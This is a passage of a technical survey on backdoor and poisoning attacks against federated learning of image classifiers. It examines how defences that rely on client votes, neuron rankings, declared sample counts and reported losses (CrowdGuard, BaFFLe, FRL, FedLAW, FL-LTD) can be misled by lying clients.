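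The client exaggerates the differences, averages them for each class of photograph, and uses a standard statistical method to reduce them to one number per model. If all the models are honest, the numbers should be spread similarly above and below the median. If statistical tests find a significant difference between the two sides, the client sorts the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as poisoned, and repeats the tests on the rest until they find no significant difference.

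This procedure assumes that the middle model is honest and that the poisoned models form the smaller group. So CrowdGuard needs an honest majority among the submitted models even before anybody votes.

### Predictions or hidden layers

In the main experiment by Rieger and colleagues, 9 of 20 clients were malicious and trained their models to look normal. Without a defence, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 80%. CrowdGuard reduced that rate to zero without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also separated poisoned from honest models perfectly when the researchers varied the data, the backdoor and the number of attackers. The only exception was the first round of training from a random starting model, when the backdoor didn't work even without CrowdGuard's help.

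The researchers also ran BaFFLe against an attacker that trained its model to avoid detection, and the attack success rate was 80%. They attribute this to BaFFLe's test, which checks only the labels a model produces, and such an attacker tries to keep those labels normal. If most honest clients miss a backdoor for this reason, no quorum can help. When 90% miss it, ten honest voters produce only one "poisoned" vote on average.

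This conflicts with the results of Andreina and colleagues, whose clients caught nearly all adaptive attacks in tests of whether a backdoor changed errors on unseen data. The difference may come from the state of the model, because BaFFLe works best once the model has settled. Their main experiments used a model that had trained for 10,000 rounds, while Rieger and colleagues started from round 100 and gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build its history. Rieger and colleagues were also comparing BaFFLe with their own defence. Their result is good evidence that BaFFLe can fail against a careful attacker, but not that it usually does.

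CrowdGuard's perfect scores need similar caution. Its designers tested two adapted attacks, one that kept the poisoned model close to the global model and one that imitated an honest model's hidden-layer behaviour. Both failed, mainly because the attacker didn't know other clients' data, according to the designers. BaFFLe's designers had made the same argument, yet the attack in the later test still had an 80% success rate. An independent attacker might find another method that works against CrowdGuard.

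### Counting votes by clustering

A better test brings honest clients' error rate closer to zero, which raises the share of liars the vote can tolerate towards half. But near that limit, one mistake by an honest client can decide a simple majority vote. Rieger and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker that controls 49% of the voters.

Suppose 49 of 100 clients are malicious. Each malicious client submits a poisoned model and votes that every model is clean. If all 51 honest clients flag a poisoned model, the vote is 51 to 49 and the server rejects it. If one honest client misses it, the vote is 50 to 50, which is not a majority for rejection, so the server accepts the model and its backdoor.

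CrowdGuard avoids this by comparing whole ballots. Each client's ballot is a list of 100 verdicts, one for each model. In the example, 50 honest clients flag all 49 poisoned models, one honest client misses one of them, and the 49 liars flag none. The ballot with the missed model differs from the other honest ballots in one place and from the liars' ballots in 48.

The server first sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity. The 51 honest ballots end up together, including the one with the mistake, and the server discards the smaller group of 49. It then adopts the most common ballot in the remaining group, which 50 clients submitted, and so rejects all 49 poisoned models despite the honest client's mistake.

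Rieger and colleagues tested false votes, which the BaFFLe paper did not. They used 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, and compared CrowdGuard's method with simpler ways of counting votes. The table shows the share of the nine poisoned models that each method rejected. No method rejected an honest model.

| Votes | Simple majority | Grouping only | Most common ballot only | CrowdGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
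| As observed in the main experiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liars approve everything; one honest client misses one poisoned model | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Liars approve everything; two honest mistakes | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
| As observed, but two clients flag an honest model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Some liars approve everything and others reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

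The third row shows why CrowdGuard needs both steps. Two of the eleven honest clients each miss a poisoned model, so only nine honest ballots are identical. The nine liars also submit identical ballots. If the server only picks the most common ballot, the two groups tie, and in the experiment the liars won the tie. CrowdGuard removes the liars' ballots first, so the nine matching honest ballots win.

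The tests do not include an attacker that makes its ballots hard to tell apart from honest ones. For example, one of the nine malicious clients could submit a poisoned model while the other eight submit honest ones, and all nine could vote that every model is clean. An honest ballot would then differ from a malicious one only in its verdict on the poisoned model. If two of the eleven honest clients miss that model, their ballots are identical to the malicious ones. The server then receives eleven ballots that approve every model and nine that flag one. It keeps the larger group and accepts the backdoor, as it would with a simple majority.

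Rieger and colleagues expected their method to handle liars who vote honestly on every model but one, and it does if all the honest clients notice that this model is poisoned. But when the ballots differ in only one verdict, grouping them amounts to a majority vote on that verdict, so it gives no extra protection against honest mistakes. However, a single poisoned model must change more to have an effect after 20 models are averaged, and a larger change should be easier to notice. Whether two honest clients would miss it depends on CrowdGuard's test, which made very few mistakes in the reported experiments.

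### When liars outnumber honest voters

CrowdGuard assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both overall and in every round. If 11 of 20 voters submit the same false ballot, their ballots form the larger group, and the server discards all nine honest ballots, however good the hidden-layer test is.

If the same hospitals take part in every round, the assumption that most voters are honest depends only on which hospitals belong to the group. The assumption is less safe if the server draws participants from a larger population. When 40% of that population is malicious, at least half of a random group of 20 will be malicious in about 24% of rounds.

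The same problem arises if only some clients have the protected hardware that CrowdGuard needs, since those clients must then vote for everyone. Rieger and colleagues calculated that, in a system of 1,000 clients, fewer than 50 voters are enough to make the risk of a malicious majority negligible when few clients are malicious. With 50 voters, the risk is less than one in a million if 20% of clients are malicious, but about 5% in every round if 40% are.

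## Client rankings of which neurons to remove

A vote can only accept or reject a model. If a backdoor gets past the vote, or if nobody looks for one until training ends, the server has to repair the model. It can do this by removing the neurons that the backdoor uses, and some designs ask clients to identify them.

### Why quiet neurons are suspect

A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer and produces a number called its activation. The activation is high when the input contains the pattern the neuron has learned to respond to, so a neuron that responds to wheels will have a high activation on photographs of cars and a low one on photographs of birds.

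A network with a backdoor must contain something that responds to the trigger. If the trigger is a white square in the corner of the image, neurons that respond only to that square stay inactive on clean images, which don't have it. Pruning (removing) these neurons should disable the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, because the network hardly uses them for its ordinary task.

Fine-Pruning, an earlier method, uses clean images to choose which neurons to remove. It measures each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, where each neuron detects one pattern across the whole image. It removes the least active neurons first and stops before accuracy falls too far. Designers still target low-activation neurons. For example, *FLAIN* (2024) flips their weight updates.

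In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues adapted this to a server without clean images by having the clients do the measuring. Each client runs its own training data through the finished model and records every neuron's average activation. The clients could send these averages to the server, but the averages might reveal something about their data, and a malicious client could report an activation of a million for a backdoor neuron to make it look like the most active in the network. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed two more restricted kinds of report.

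### Rankings and keep-or-remove votes

In the ranking vote, each client lists the neurons in order of activation, and the server averages each neuron's position:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_k^{i}$$

Here $R_k^i$ is the rank that client $i$ gives neuron $k$, and $N$ is the number of clients. The server removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active on average, while testing the model on a small validation set. It stops when accuracy falls too far.

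The keep-or-remove vote simplifies the report further. The server announces a pruning rate, such as 40%, and each client votes to remove the least active 40% of neurons and keep the rest. The server removes the neurons with the fewest "keep" votes first, again checking accuracy as it goes. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments, but the server has no good way to choose one in advance. In practice it might have to try several, and each would require another exchange of messages.

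If ten clients each rank 50 neurons from 1 (quietest) to 50 (busiest), one malicious client can raise a neuron's mean rank by at most 49 / 10 = 4.9 places, by moving it from 1 to 50. Four malicious clients can raise it by at most 19.6. With $N$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, and $C$ neurons, the limit is $m(C-1)/N$ places. In the keep-or-remove vote, each false vote changes a neuron's tally by one.

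Wu and colleagues preferred binary votes partly because false rankings have more influence when the model has more neurons. A false ranking can indeed shift a neuron by more places in a larger model, but the range of ranks grows too. A shift of 4.9 places is a tenth of the distance from rank 1 to rank 50, the same fraction as one vote out of ten.

Binary votes do better for another reason, which is that they let an honest client express a mild preference at full strength. Suppose every honest client puts a backdoor neuron at rank 10 and a useful neuron at rank 30. Three of the ten clients are malicious and put the backdoor neuron at 50 and the useful one at 1. The mean ranks are then

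- backdoor neuron: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22.0
- useful neuron: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 1 = 21.3

The server therefore removes the useful neuron first. With binary votes and a pruning rate of 40%, however, all seven honest clients vote to remove the backdoor neuron and keep the useful one. The backdoor neuron gets three "keep" votes and the useful one gets seven, so the server removes the backdoor neuron first. It would still do so with four lying clients, when the useful neuron would get six "keep" votes and the backdoor neuron four.

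This advantage depends on honest clients agreeing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022) maintain in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, a later version of the work, that an attacker would need a majority of the clients to manipulate the binary vote. But a minority could be enough when clients hold different data. In their original experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each client held only three of the ten digits, so on average three clients in ten had any 7s. A neuron that mattered only for 7s would look inactive to the others. If three clients in ten lied, about two of the seven honest ones would vote to keep that neuron, while all three liars would vote to keep the backdoor neuron. The server would then remove the useful neuron first. Few neurons are likely to be this specialised, but non-IID data weaken this vote just as they tighten the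 quorum condition for votes on whole models.

Attackers can also protect the backdoor by getting useful neurons removed early. Accuracy falls when the server removes neurons that the ordinary task needs, so the server stops before it reaches any backdoor neurons later in the sequence. Even an accurate test on the server's own data does not prevent this, because the clients' rankings determine the order in which the server tries the neurons.

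### When clients also decide where to stop

If the server has no representative validation set, it asks the clients for a second round of reports. It sends them the agreed pruning sequence, and each client measures the model's accuracy on its own data at different pruning rates. The server uses the reported accuracies to decide how many neurons to remove.

Asking clients to report the model's accuracy brings back the kind of raw number that the rankings were meant to avoid. The original paper does not specify how the server should combine the accuracies, so suppose it averages them and stops when the average falls by more than one percentage point between tests. (An MNIST experiment in the paper used a one-point threshold, but there the server did the testing.) Ten clients test the model before and after the server removes five neurons. The nine honest clients see accuracy fall from 98.0%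 to 97.5%, while the malicious client reports a fall from 98% to 92%. The average fall is (9 × 0.5 + 6) / 10 = 1.05 points, so the server stops and any backdoor neurons later in the sequence remain in the model.

The lie would be hard to spot, because an honest client whose data contained only three digits could also see accuracy fall by six points if the server had removed a neuron needed to recognise one of them. Using the median report would stop a single liar, but it would also ignore the few honest clients that the pruning had harmed.

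A dishonest client has more trouble making the server remove so many neurons that the model stops working well. It can report that accuracy has dropped from 98% to zero, but it cannot report more than 100%. So if the server averages the clients' reports, false accuracy reports are much better suited to protecting a backdoor than to causing excessive pruning.

### What pruning achieved

The MNIST tests covered 18 backdoors. Nine made the model classify a 9 as another digit, and the other nine did the reverse. Before pruning, every backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 99.6%. The server then removed 30 to 40 of the 50 neurons in the chosen layer.

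Pruning brought the success rate below 10% in five of the 18 cases with rankings, and in the same five plus two more with binary votes. Each case has only one result, so this difference is weak evidence that binary votes are better. More strikingly, the success rate stayed above 97% in the other 11 cases, whichever report the clients sent.

Wu and colleagues explain that some backdoors use neurons that the ordinary task also needs. These neurons are active on clean images, so honest clients' rankings protect them from pruning. The effect of pruning also depended on the trigger. In another test, where the backdoor was meant to make the model classify a 9 as a 1, pruning alone defeated a trigger of nine pixels but had almost no effect on triggers of one, three, five or seven.

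The researchers therefore added a step that the server carries out itself. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the pruned layer, and sets to zero any weight outside

$$\mu \pm \Delta\,\sigma$$

If the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 3, the server removes every weight above 0.3 or below −0.3. The reasoning is that when most neurons support the correct answer, the few that support the backdoor need unusually large weights to outweigh them. The server can start with a high $\Delta$ and lower it until accuracy begins to fall.

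Clients can also fine-tune the pruned model by training it for a few more rounds to recover lost accuracy. The server limits the extreme weights after this training. The table gives average attack success rates, with average accuracy on clean images in brackets where available.

| Dataset | No defence | Pruning alone | Pruning and weight limit | With fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% (98.3%) | 72.4% | 8.4% (94.4%) | 4.7% (96.9%) |
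| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 99.7% (88.1%) | 23.6% | 1.9% (82.5%) | 6.4% (86.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% (72.4%) | 46.6% | 13.0% (71.0%) | 32.7% (71.5%) |

The averages for pruning alone come from the individual cases. The MNIST average uses rankings and a separate set of training runs, so it is only roughly comparable with the rest of its row.

The weight limit accounted for much of the defence's effect, but it could not always replace pruning. On a small MNIST network with 16 neurons in its second layer, the limit alone reduced the average attack success rate from over 99% to 3.2%. On the larger network, with 50 neurons in that layer, the limit alone had no effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a larger network can spread across many spare neurons without relying on extreme weights. Pruning removes the spare neurons, and the limit then works on what remains.

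Clients' reports are therefore still useful in larger networks, although the experiments do not show that the reports had to come from clients. A server with enough clean data to test each stage of pruning could run the same data through the model and rank the neurons itself. Clients' rankings are most useful when the server's data are too unrepresentative for this, but the server may then also need clients' accuracy reports, which are easier to falsify.

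The CIFAR-10 results show that fine-tuning also has a weakness. Four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in fine-tuning. The backdoor that targeted class 4 succeeded 4.1% of the time after pruning and the weight limit, but 49.1% of the time when the server included fine-tuning.

### How well the method withstands false rankings

Wu and colleagues considered two ways to attack the pruning step. In one, malicious clients send false rankings that make backdoor neurons appear more important than useful ones. In the other, the attacker trains the backdoor to use neurons that clean images also activate, so that honest clients will rank them as worth keeping.

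The paper reports that neither attack had much influence and that the attack success rate still fell significantly. It attributes this to the attackers being only 10% of the clients and to the small effect of each false ranking. But it gives no table, graph or success rate for these tests, and does not name the dataset. It also does not say that the four malicious clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment falsified their rankings, so the results of that experiment cannot be used as evidence about false rankings.

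The claim is plausible when one client in ten lies, because that client can move a neuron by at most 4.9 places. Four lying clients can move one by up to 19.6 places, so the claim may not hold for them. The reported success rates also combine the effects of the rankings and the weight limit. If the limit removes a backdoor that false rankings have protected, the final success rate will be low even though the ranking vote failed. Testing the claim would require measuring the success rate after pruning alone, with and without false rankings, for several shares of malicious clients.

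The two attacks might also work better together. An attacker could train a backdoor into moderately active neurons, close to the point where the server is likely to stop pruning, and then use false rankings to move them a few places so that the server keeps them. The server reveals which neurons it has removed when it sends the pruned model to clients for fine-tuning, although Wu and colleagues thought it nearly impossible in practice for an attacker to learn this. A malicious client can then train the backdoor into the neurons that remain.

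### Learning from rankings alone

Federated Rank Learning goes further by restricting clients to rankings throughout training. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed it in *FRL* as a defence against untargeted poisoning. The server creates a network with random weights that never change, and training consists of choosing which connections between neurons, called edges, to keep. Each client ranks the edges by how useful they are on its own data. The server adds up the ranks and keeps the top half of the edges.

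FRL's rankings replace updates, so they are not reports in the sense used so far. But the server combines them much as it combines neuron rankings in federated pruning, so FRL is a good test of whether restricting the form of a message is enough to control a lying client.

Restricting clients to rankings prevents them from sending enormous numbers. Four edges have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, whereas an ordinary update can contain almost any values. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe this as giving each client a single vote. On CIFAR-10, FRL's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% when 10% of clients were malicious, and to 69.5% when 20% were. Ordinary federated learning fell from 85.4% to 58.8% with 10% malicious clients when the server used Multi-Krum, so the restriction helped against the attacks in those tests.

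Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a stronger attack in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*. They noticed that most of the changes earlier attackers made had no effect, because a change affects the model only if it moves an edge across the cutoff. The attack used to test FRL had malicious clients submit the honest ranking in reverse, which moves every edge but leaves most of them on the same side of the cutoff.

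If the server in the ten-client example keeps every edge with a mean rank above 25, one liar cannot save an edge at 5 but may be able to save one at 24, because it can raise a mean rank by at most 4.9 places. Gong and colleagues derived the same limit for the sum of the ranks. With $n$ edges, $m$ malicious clients can shift an edge's sum by at most $m(n-1)$. In their tests, one malicious client among 25 could potentially push about 10% of the edges across the cutoff. When 40% of clients were malicious, they could potentially push any edge across it.

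The attacker can estimate which edges are vulnerable without seeing honest clients' rankings, using either its own data or the previous global ranking, which the server sends to everyone. These estimates identified more than 95% of the vulnerable edges. The attacker then searches for the false rankings that disturb those edges most.

Gong and colleagues tested the new attack over 500 rounds, with the server selecting 25 of 1,000 clients in each round. When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to about 24%, while the reversed ranking reduced it only to about 73%. With 10% malicious clients, the new attack still reduced accuracy to about 30%. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Beyond Denial-of-Service* that an attacker can also steer a ranking-based model towards a chosen accuracy while training appears to progress normally.

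Gong and colleagues tried filtering the rankings with a defence that compares the edges each client wants to keep and discards the group of clients that overlaps least with the others. Under attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was still only about 26%. Without an attack, the filter reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 75.6% because it discarded honest clients. Honest clients already rank edges near the cutoff differently, and the attacker changes those same edges.

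Restricting clients to rankings limits how far each one can move the result, but a minority can still do serious damage by concentrating on close decisions. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to federated pruning. Gong and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, and an attacker in FRL has hundreds of rounds to act, while clients in federated pruning may submit rankings only once. However, an attacker protecting a backdoor may need to keep only a few neurons from being removed, and it can choose which ones when it trains the backdoor.

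## Sample counts and losses that clients declare

A declared number, unlike a vote or a ranking, has no built-in limit on how far it can move the result. Unless the server sets a limit, a single client can sometimes decide the result.

### Claiming too many examples

Federated Averaging weights each update by the number of training examples the client reports. Suppose nine honest clients have 1,000 examples each and a malicious client claims 9,000. The reported total is 18,000, so the malicious client gets half the weight. If it claimed 81,000, it would get 90% of the weight.

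A false count can also get around norm clipping. In the earlier example of model replacement, ten clients had equal weight, so the attacker had to multiply its change by ten. If a false count gives it half the total weight, it needs to multiply by only two, and with 90% by only about 1.1. If the server clips updates before weighting them, a false count can therefore restore much of the influence that clipping removed.

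*Federated Learning* (2021), a signal-processing overview of the field, points out that a client can change how the server combines everybody's updates by declaring a false dataset size. It suggests adapting robust rules such as the median to unequal datasets by first multiplying each update by the client's share of the data times the number of clients. If ten clients each truthfully declare 1,000 examples, this factor is 1 for all of them. If one of them instead claims 9,000, the factor for each honest client falls to 10 × 1,000 / 18,000 = 0.56.

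The median still excludes the lying client's update if it is extreme, but the honest updates are now about half their proper size. If the client claims 991,000 examples, the factor falls to 0.01 and training almost stops. A rule that should withstand four bad updates out of ten can therefore fail because of one unchecked sample count.

### What caps and equal weights cost

The simplest remedy is for the server to cap the sample counts that clients claim. If it treats any claim above 2,000 as 2,000, the liar's share of the weight falls to 2,000 / 11,000, or 18%. If the server weights all clients equally, the share falls to 10%, and sample counts no longer affect the weighting. The table also shows what happens when three of the ten clients lie.

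| Rule | Weight of one liar in ten | Combined weight of three liars in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, each liar claims 9,000 | 50% | 79% |
| Cap of 2,000 | 18% | 46% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 30% |

A cap on declared sample counts works less well against several lying clients because each can claim the maximum. The server also has to choose the cap without knowing the true counts. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes a defence that truncates weights in this way and lists the choice of settings as its drawback, although the defence's designers offer procedures for choosing them. If the cap is high, clients can still inflate their counts modestly. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *UA-FedRec*, note that honest clients' counts in news recommendation vary so widely that an inflated count can fall within the normal range.

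A strict cap hurts honest clients with a lot of data. If the tenth client really had 9,000 examples, it would hold half the data but get only 18% of the weight. Each of its examples would count two-ninths as much as an example on another client, or one-ninth as much if all clients had equal weight. If this client is a large hospital and the only one that treats a certain disease, the model will learn less about that disease.

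Weighting clients equally instead of by their number of examples also changes the goal of training, from the lowest average error per example to the lowest average error per client. The per-client goal may well be better for a keyboard, since people who type all day would no longer dominate the model. It makes less sense for hospitals, where each example may be a patient.

### The weight attack

Neither remedy deals with a client that has very little data and claims an ordinary amount. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested this lie in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They call it a "weight attack", and use the same name for the more obvious version, in which a client with an ordinary amount of data claims far more. They did not test that version because they expected a server to notice unusually large claims and ask for proof.

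The experiment used 20 clients to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and every client took part in every round. Honest clients had 2,500 images each. The attackers had 100 each but claimed 2,500, so every client got the same weight. The attackers trained on their few images in the normal way. When there were eight attackers, they held 2.6% of the data but had 40% of the weight.

Shi and colleagues tested the defences Multi-Krum, Median, FABA and Zeno. FABA discards the updates furthest from the average, and Zeno scores each update on the server's small, clean dataset.

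- With 20% attackers, all four defences lost some accuracy, and Zeno did slightly worse than the others.
- With 30%, Multi-Krum and FABA lost much more, while Median and Zeno reached about 52%.
- With 40%, Zeno held steady and the other three fell further.
- With 50%, training failed to converge under Multi-Krum and FABA, which ended at about 20%. Median and Zeno were about 10% below the accuracy without attackers.

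The researchers also compared the weight attack with two standard attacks, training on wrong labels and reversing the update. With 40% of clients attacking and either Multi-Krum or FABA as the defence, the standard attacks reduced accuracy by 2% to 5%, while the weight attack reduced it by 20%.

Updates that were merely poor did more damage than hostile ones. Shi and colleagues explain that Multi-Krum and FABA tend to exclude updates far from the overall distribution. A client with 100 images takes far fewer training steps per pass than one with 2,500, so its update is probably smaller, and small updates lie close together. Multi-Krum may therefore have selected the attackers' updates over the honest ones.

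Honest clients held 50,000 images when there were no attackers but only 30,000 when there were eight, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if the server had excluded every attacker. But the smaller amount of honest data probably explains little of the 20% loss, because the honest clients presumably held the same 30,000 images in the comparison with the two standard attacks. A more serious limitation is that the test did not use non-IID data, which would have made poor updates even harder to spot.

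Capping the declared sample counts would not have helped, because the attackers claimed the same number of images as every other client. Weighting all clients equally would not have helped either, and the attackers would then not have needed to lie about their counts. A server that ignores sample counts is safe from inflated ones, but it gives a client with 100 images as much influence as one with 2,500.

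Clients may overstate their sample counts without wanting to harm the model. Shi and colleagues observe that every client receives the same final model however much it contributes, so a lazy client could train on a few images and claim thousands. They suggest basing clients' rewards on several measures of their contribution, including the quality of their updates and their past behaviour.

### Weights that depend on reported losses

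A server could instead weight clients by their losses, assuming that a client is more likely to be honest if the model does well on its data. But a client that measures its own loss can lie about that too. Suppose each client's weight is proportional to one divided by its reported loss. Nine honest clients that each report a loss of 0.5 get 2 units of weight apiece, or 18 in total. A liar that reports 0.05 gets 20 units, more than all nine together.

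Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, propose a more careful design called FedLAW for small, stable groups of clients such as hospitals and banks. They argue that equal weights cause trouble even after a defence has removed the attackers, because the remaining clients may have many examples of some labels and few of others. FedLAW therefore learns the weights along with the model, by looking for the combination that minimises

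$$\sum_i w_i\, f_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model, $w_i$ is client $i$'s weight and $f_i$ is its loss. Without further limits, this would hand all the weight to whoever reported the lowest loss. The server therefore caps each weight and limits how many clients can have any weight at all.

If the server expects three attackers among ten clients, it can keep seven clients and cap each weight at one-seventh. Since the weights must add up to 1, all seven clients then get one-seventh, and learning the weights only means choosing which three clients to exclude. Looser limits let the weights differ, as the designers intended, but also give more influence to a client that lies successfully.

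Each round has two exchanges. The server first sends out the current model, collects updates and uses the existing weights to build a trial model. It then sends the trial model to the clients, which return a second update and their loss on that model. Finally, the server gives each client a score:

$$h_i = w_i + \beta\left(\alpha\,\langle u_i, \bar{u}\rangle - f_i\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the client's first update, $\bar{u}$ is the weighted average of the second updates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The term $\langle u_i, \bar{u}\rangle$ is positive when the two updates point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores, adjusts their weights to keep them within the cap, and applies the reweighted updates to the model.

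A client can therefore raise its score by reporting a lower loss, but the score also depends on how well its update agrees with the average. Suppose this agreement adds 0.4 inside the brackets for an honest client and subtracts 0.4 for an attacker that reverses its update. If both start with the same weight, the attacker must report a loss more than 0.8 below the honest client's to score higher. This is impossible when honest clients report 0.5, because the loss cannot be negative, but when they report 1.5, a claim of 0.6 is enough.

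This comparison helps because an attacker can report a false loss without giving anything up, but it usually does less damage if it makes its update agree with the honest ones, since the update is what changes the model. FedLAW makes a false loss less useful to an attacker whose update looks hostile, but it never establishes whether the loss is true.

To measure how much client updates help FedLAW judge clients, Parsa and colleagues built a version that used only losses. In one test, four of ten clients reversed their updates but had normal losses. Both versions eventually excluded these clients, but the full version did so sooner. However, unless the server can compute the weights on encrypted data, it needs to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides.

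### How FedLAW handled false losses

The most relevant experiment used MNIST and 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The data were strongly non-IID, with 90% of each digit's images going to one group of clients. The malicious clients reversed their updates, added a little random noise and under-reported their losses by up to one standard deviation of the honest clients' losses.

Each malicious client started with about 0.5% of the weight. When they reported the honest clients' average loss, their mean weight fell almost to zero by about round 22. When they reported losses lower than that average by 0.3 or by one standard deviation, it fell almost to zero by about round 28. Under-reporting therefore gave them roughly six more rounds of influence. The combined weight of all 80 malicious clients fell from 40% to less than 1%.

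This test is better evidence than the voting experiments with BaFFLe because its clients actually lied, but their lies were small. In a separate measurement on MNIST, honest clients' losses differed from their average by about 0.04, while typical training losses were around 1. One standard deviation was therefore probably a few hundredths, far too little to offset a reversed update in the example above.

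Parsa and colleagues did not test larger lies because they expected the server to filter them out first. They suggest rejecting losses that are unusually far below the others, and consider 1.5 to 2 standard deviations easy to spot. But the server does not know which losses are honest, so it has to calculate the average and standard deviation from all 200 reports. If the 80 liars all report the same very low loss, they lower the average and increase the standard deviation. However low that loss is, it is at most about 1.22 standard deviations below the average, so a filter set at 1.5 would never catch them.

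The researchers also mention a filter that uses medians, which should work better because fewer than half of the clients lie. But 80 liars would still shift the median and make the reports look more spread out than they are. The choice of filter matters because FedLAW's mathematical guarantee depends on it. The guarantee limits how far the combined update can be from the honest average, and it becomes weaker as the gap between honest and reported losses grows.

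### When the loss and the update agree

An attacker can also avoid the conflict by sending an update that points roughly the same way as the honest ones. Parsa and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, suggest that this attack can do more harm than they claim. They argue that it is weak, because an update close to the honest average cannot steer the model far and the cap limits its weight.

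One attack tested, "A Little Is Enough", keeps malicious updates close to the honest average. The attackers have clean data, so even their true losses should look normal. The table compares the model's accuracy under this attack with its accuracy under an attack that reverses the update, when the clients' data were moderately non-IID.

| Malicious clients | Reversed updates, plain averaging | Reversed updates, FedLAW | Near-honest updates, plain averaging | Near-honest updates, FedLAW |
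|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.6% | 42.5% | 43.1% | 40.9% |
| 20% | 31.5% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 36.9% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 40.1% | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 38.0% | 9.0% | 7.5% |

FedLAW protected the model well from reversed updates, even when plain averaging produced a model no better than guessing. Against updates close to honest ones, the model did slightly worse with FedLAW than with no defence, at every share of attackers. With 40% attackers, many small changes in the same direction ruined the model, and neither of FedLAW's two signals prevented this.

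A client planting a backdoor can also declare a loss that agrees with its update. In the main experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FedLAW identified every such client. Parsa and colleagues explain that poisoned data raise a client's loss, because a model trained mostly on clean data gets the poisoned examples wrong. But a malicious client could train on poisoned images and measure its loss only on clean ones. The loss would be accurate for those clean images, and the server could not tell that the client had left out the poisoned ones. The server would then have only the update as evidence, and a backdoored update may mostly agree with the honest ones because it also has to preserve accuracy on the ordinary task.

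### Judging clients by their loss trend alone

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, a paper from January 2026, proposes a defence called FL-LTD that monitors only how each client's loss changes over time. It does not inspect the content of the updates, partly because doing so can reveal private information. Each client calculates its own average training loss and sends it to the server with its update.

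The server compares this loss with the one the same client reported in the previous round:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{|\text{new loss} - \text{previous loss}|}{\text{previous loss}}$$

The server adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. It flags a client if its loss changes by an unusually large amount, which may indicate an attack. It also flags a client whose loss is still high but barely changes, which may mean that the client is not training. A flagged client stays in the average with a reduced weight and regains its full weight after a set number of rounds without another flag.

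Suppose the server flags any client whose reported loss changes by more than 50% or less than 2% from one report to the next. It would flag a client whose loss rises from 0.80 to 2.40, a change of 200%, and a client that reports 0.80 twice. But a client could invent the losses 0.80, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.54 before training begins and pass every time, because each fall is between 11% and 13%.

The paper tests FL-LTD on MNIST over 20 rounds with five clients, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with plain averaging. The malicious client's reported losses showed abrupt spikes and inconsistent changes, which FL-LTD checks for. The paper reports no test in which the client sent a smooth series of invented losses.

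The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the attacker altered its reported loss and did not directly modify its update. But plain averaging doesn't use losses, so a false loss alone should not have affected it. Something else must have reduced plain averaging's accuracy to 0.41, perhaps a harmful update from the same client. The paper does not explain the drop. The experiment therefore shows that FL-LTD did better in that set-up, but not that false losses caused the damage or that the server could detect a client that chose its false losses carefully.

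In FL-LTD, unlike in voting, a client cannot get another client flagged simply by making a false claim about it, but it might still do so indirectly. If a malicious client sends an update that damages the model, the honest clients' losses will jump in the next round, while the attacker continues to report a smooth decline. The server would then flag the honest clients. If there are five equally weighted clients and the server reduces the weight of the four honest ones to 0.2, the attacker's share of the total rises from 20% to 1 / 1.8, or 56%.

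The server might catch this attacker by checking each client's reported loss against its update, as FedLAW does, because an update that damages the model would probably conflict with those from honest clients. But this would require the server to inspect the updates, which FL-LTD was designed to avoid.

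## How defences run by the server alone differ

A server that collects no votes, rankings or losses from clients cannot be misled by false ones. It decides how to handle updates from untrusted clients using only the updates, $U$, and any data of its own, $S$, so its decision can be written as $f(U, S)$. A defence that also relies on client reports, $R$, computes $f(U, S, R)$. The attacker chooses part of $U$ in both cases, and also chooses part of $R$ when the defence uses reports.

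When the server alone runs the defence, a malicious update has to both damage the model and pass inspection, and these aims usually conflict. Norm clipping, for example, weakens an attack by shrinking an update that a client has scaled up to outweigh the others. A false report, by contrast, never becomes part of the model, so the attacker can choose it purely for its effect on the verdict. A client can vote "clean" on a poisoned model without weakening its attack.

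In practice, many server-only defences have a weakness similar to that of defences that trust client reports. They judge each update by comparing it with the others, so a malicious client can send an update mainly to make another malicious update look normal or an honest one look odd. Such an update works much like a false vote, and these defences need an honest majority for the same reason that voting does.

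### Comparing updates with one another

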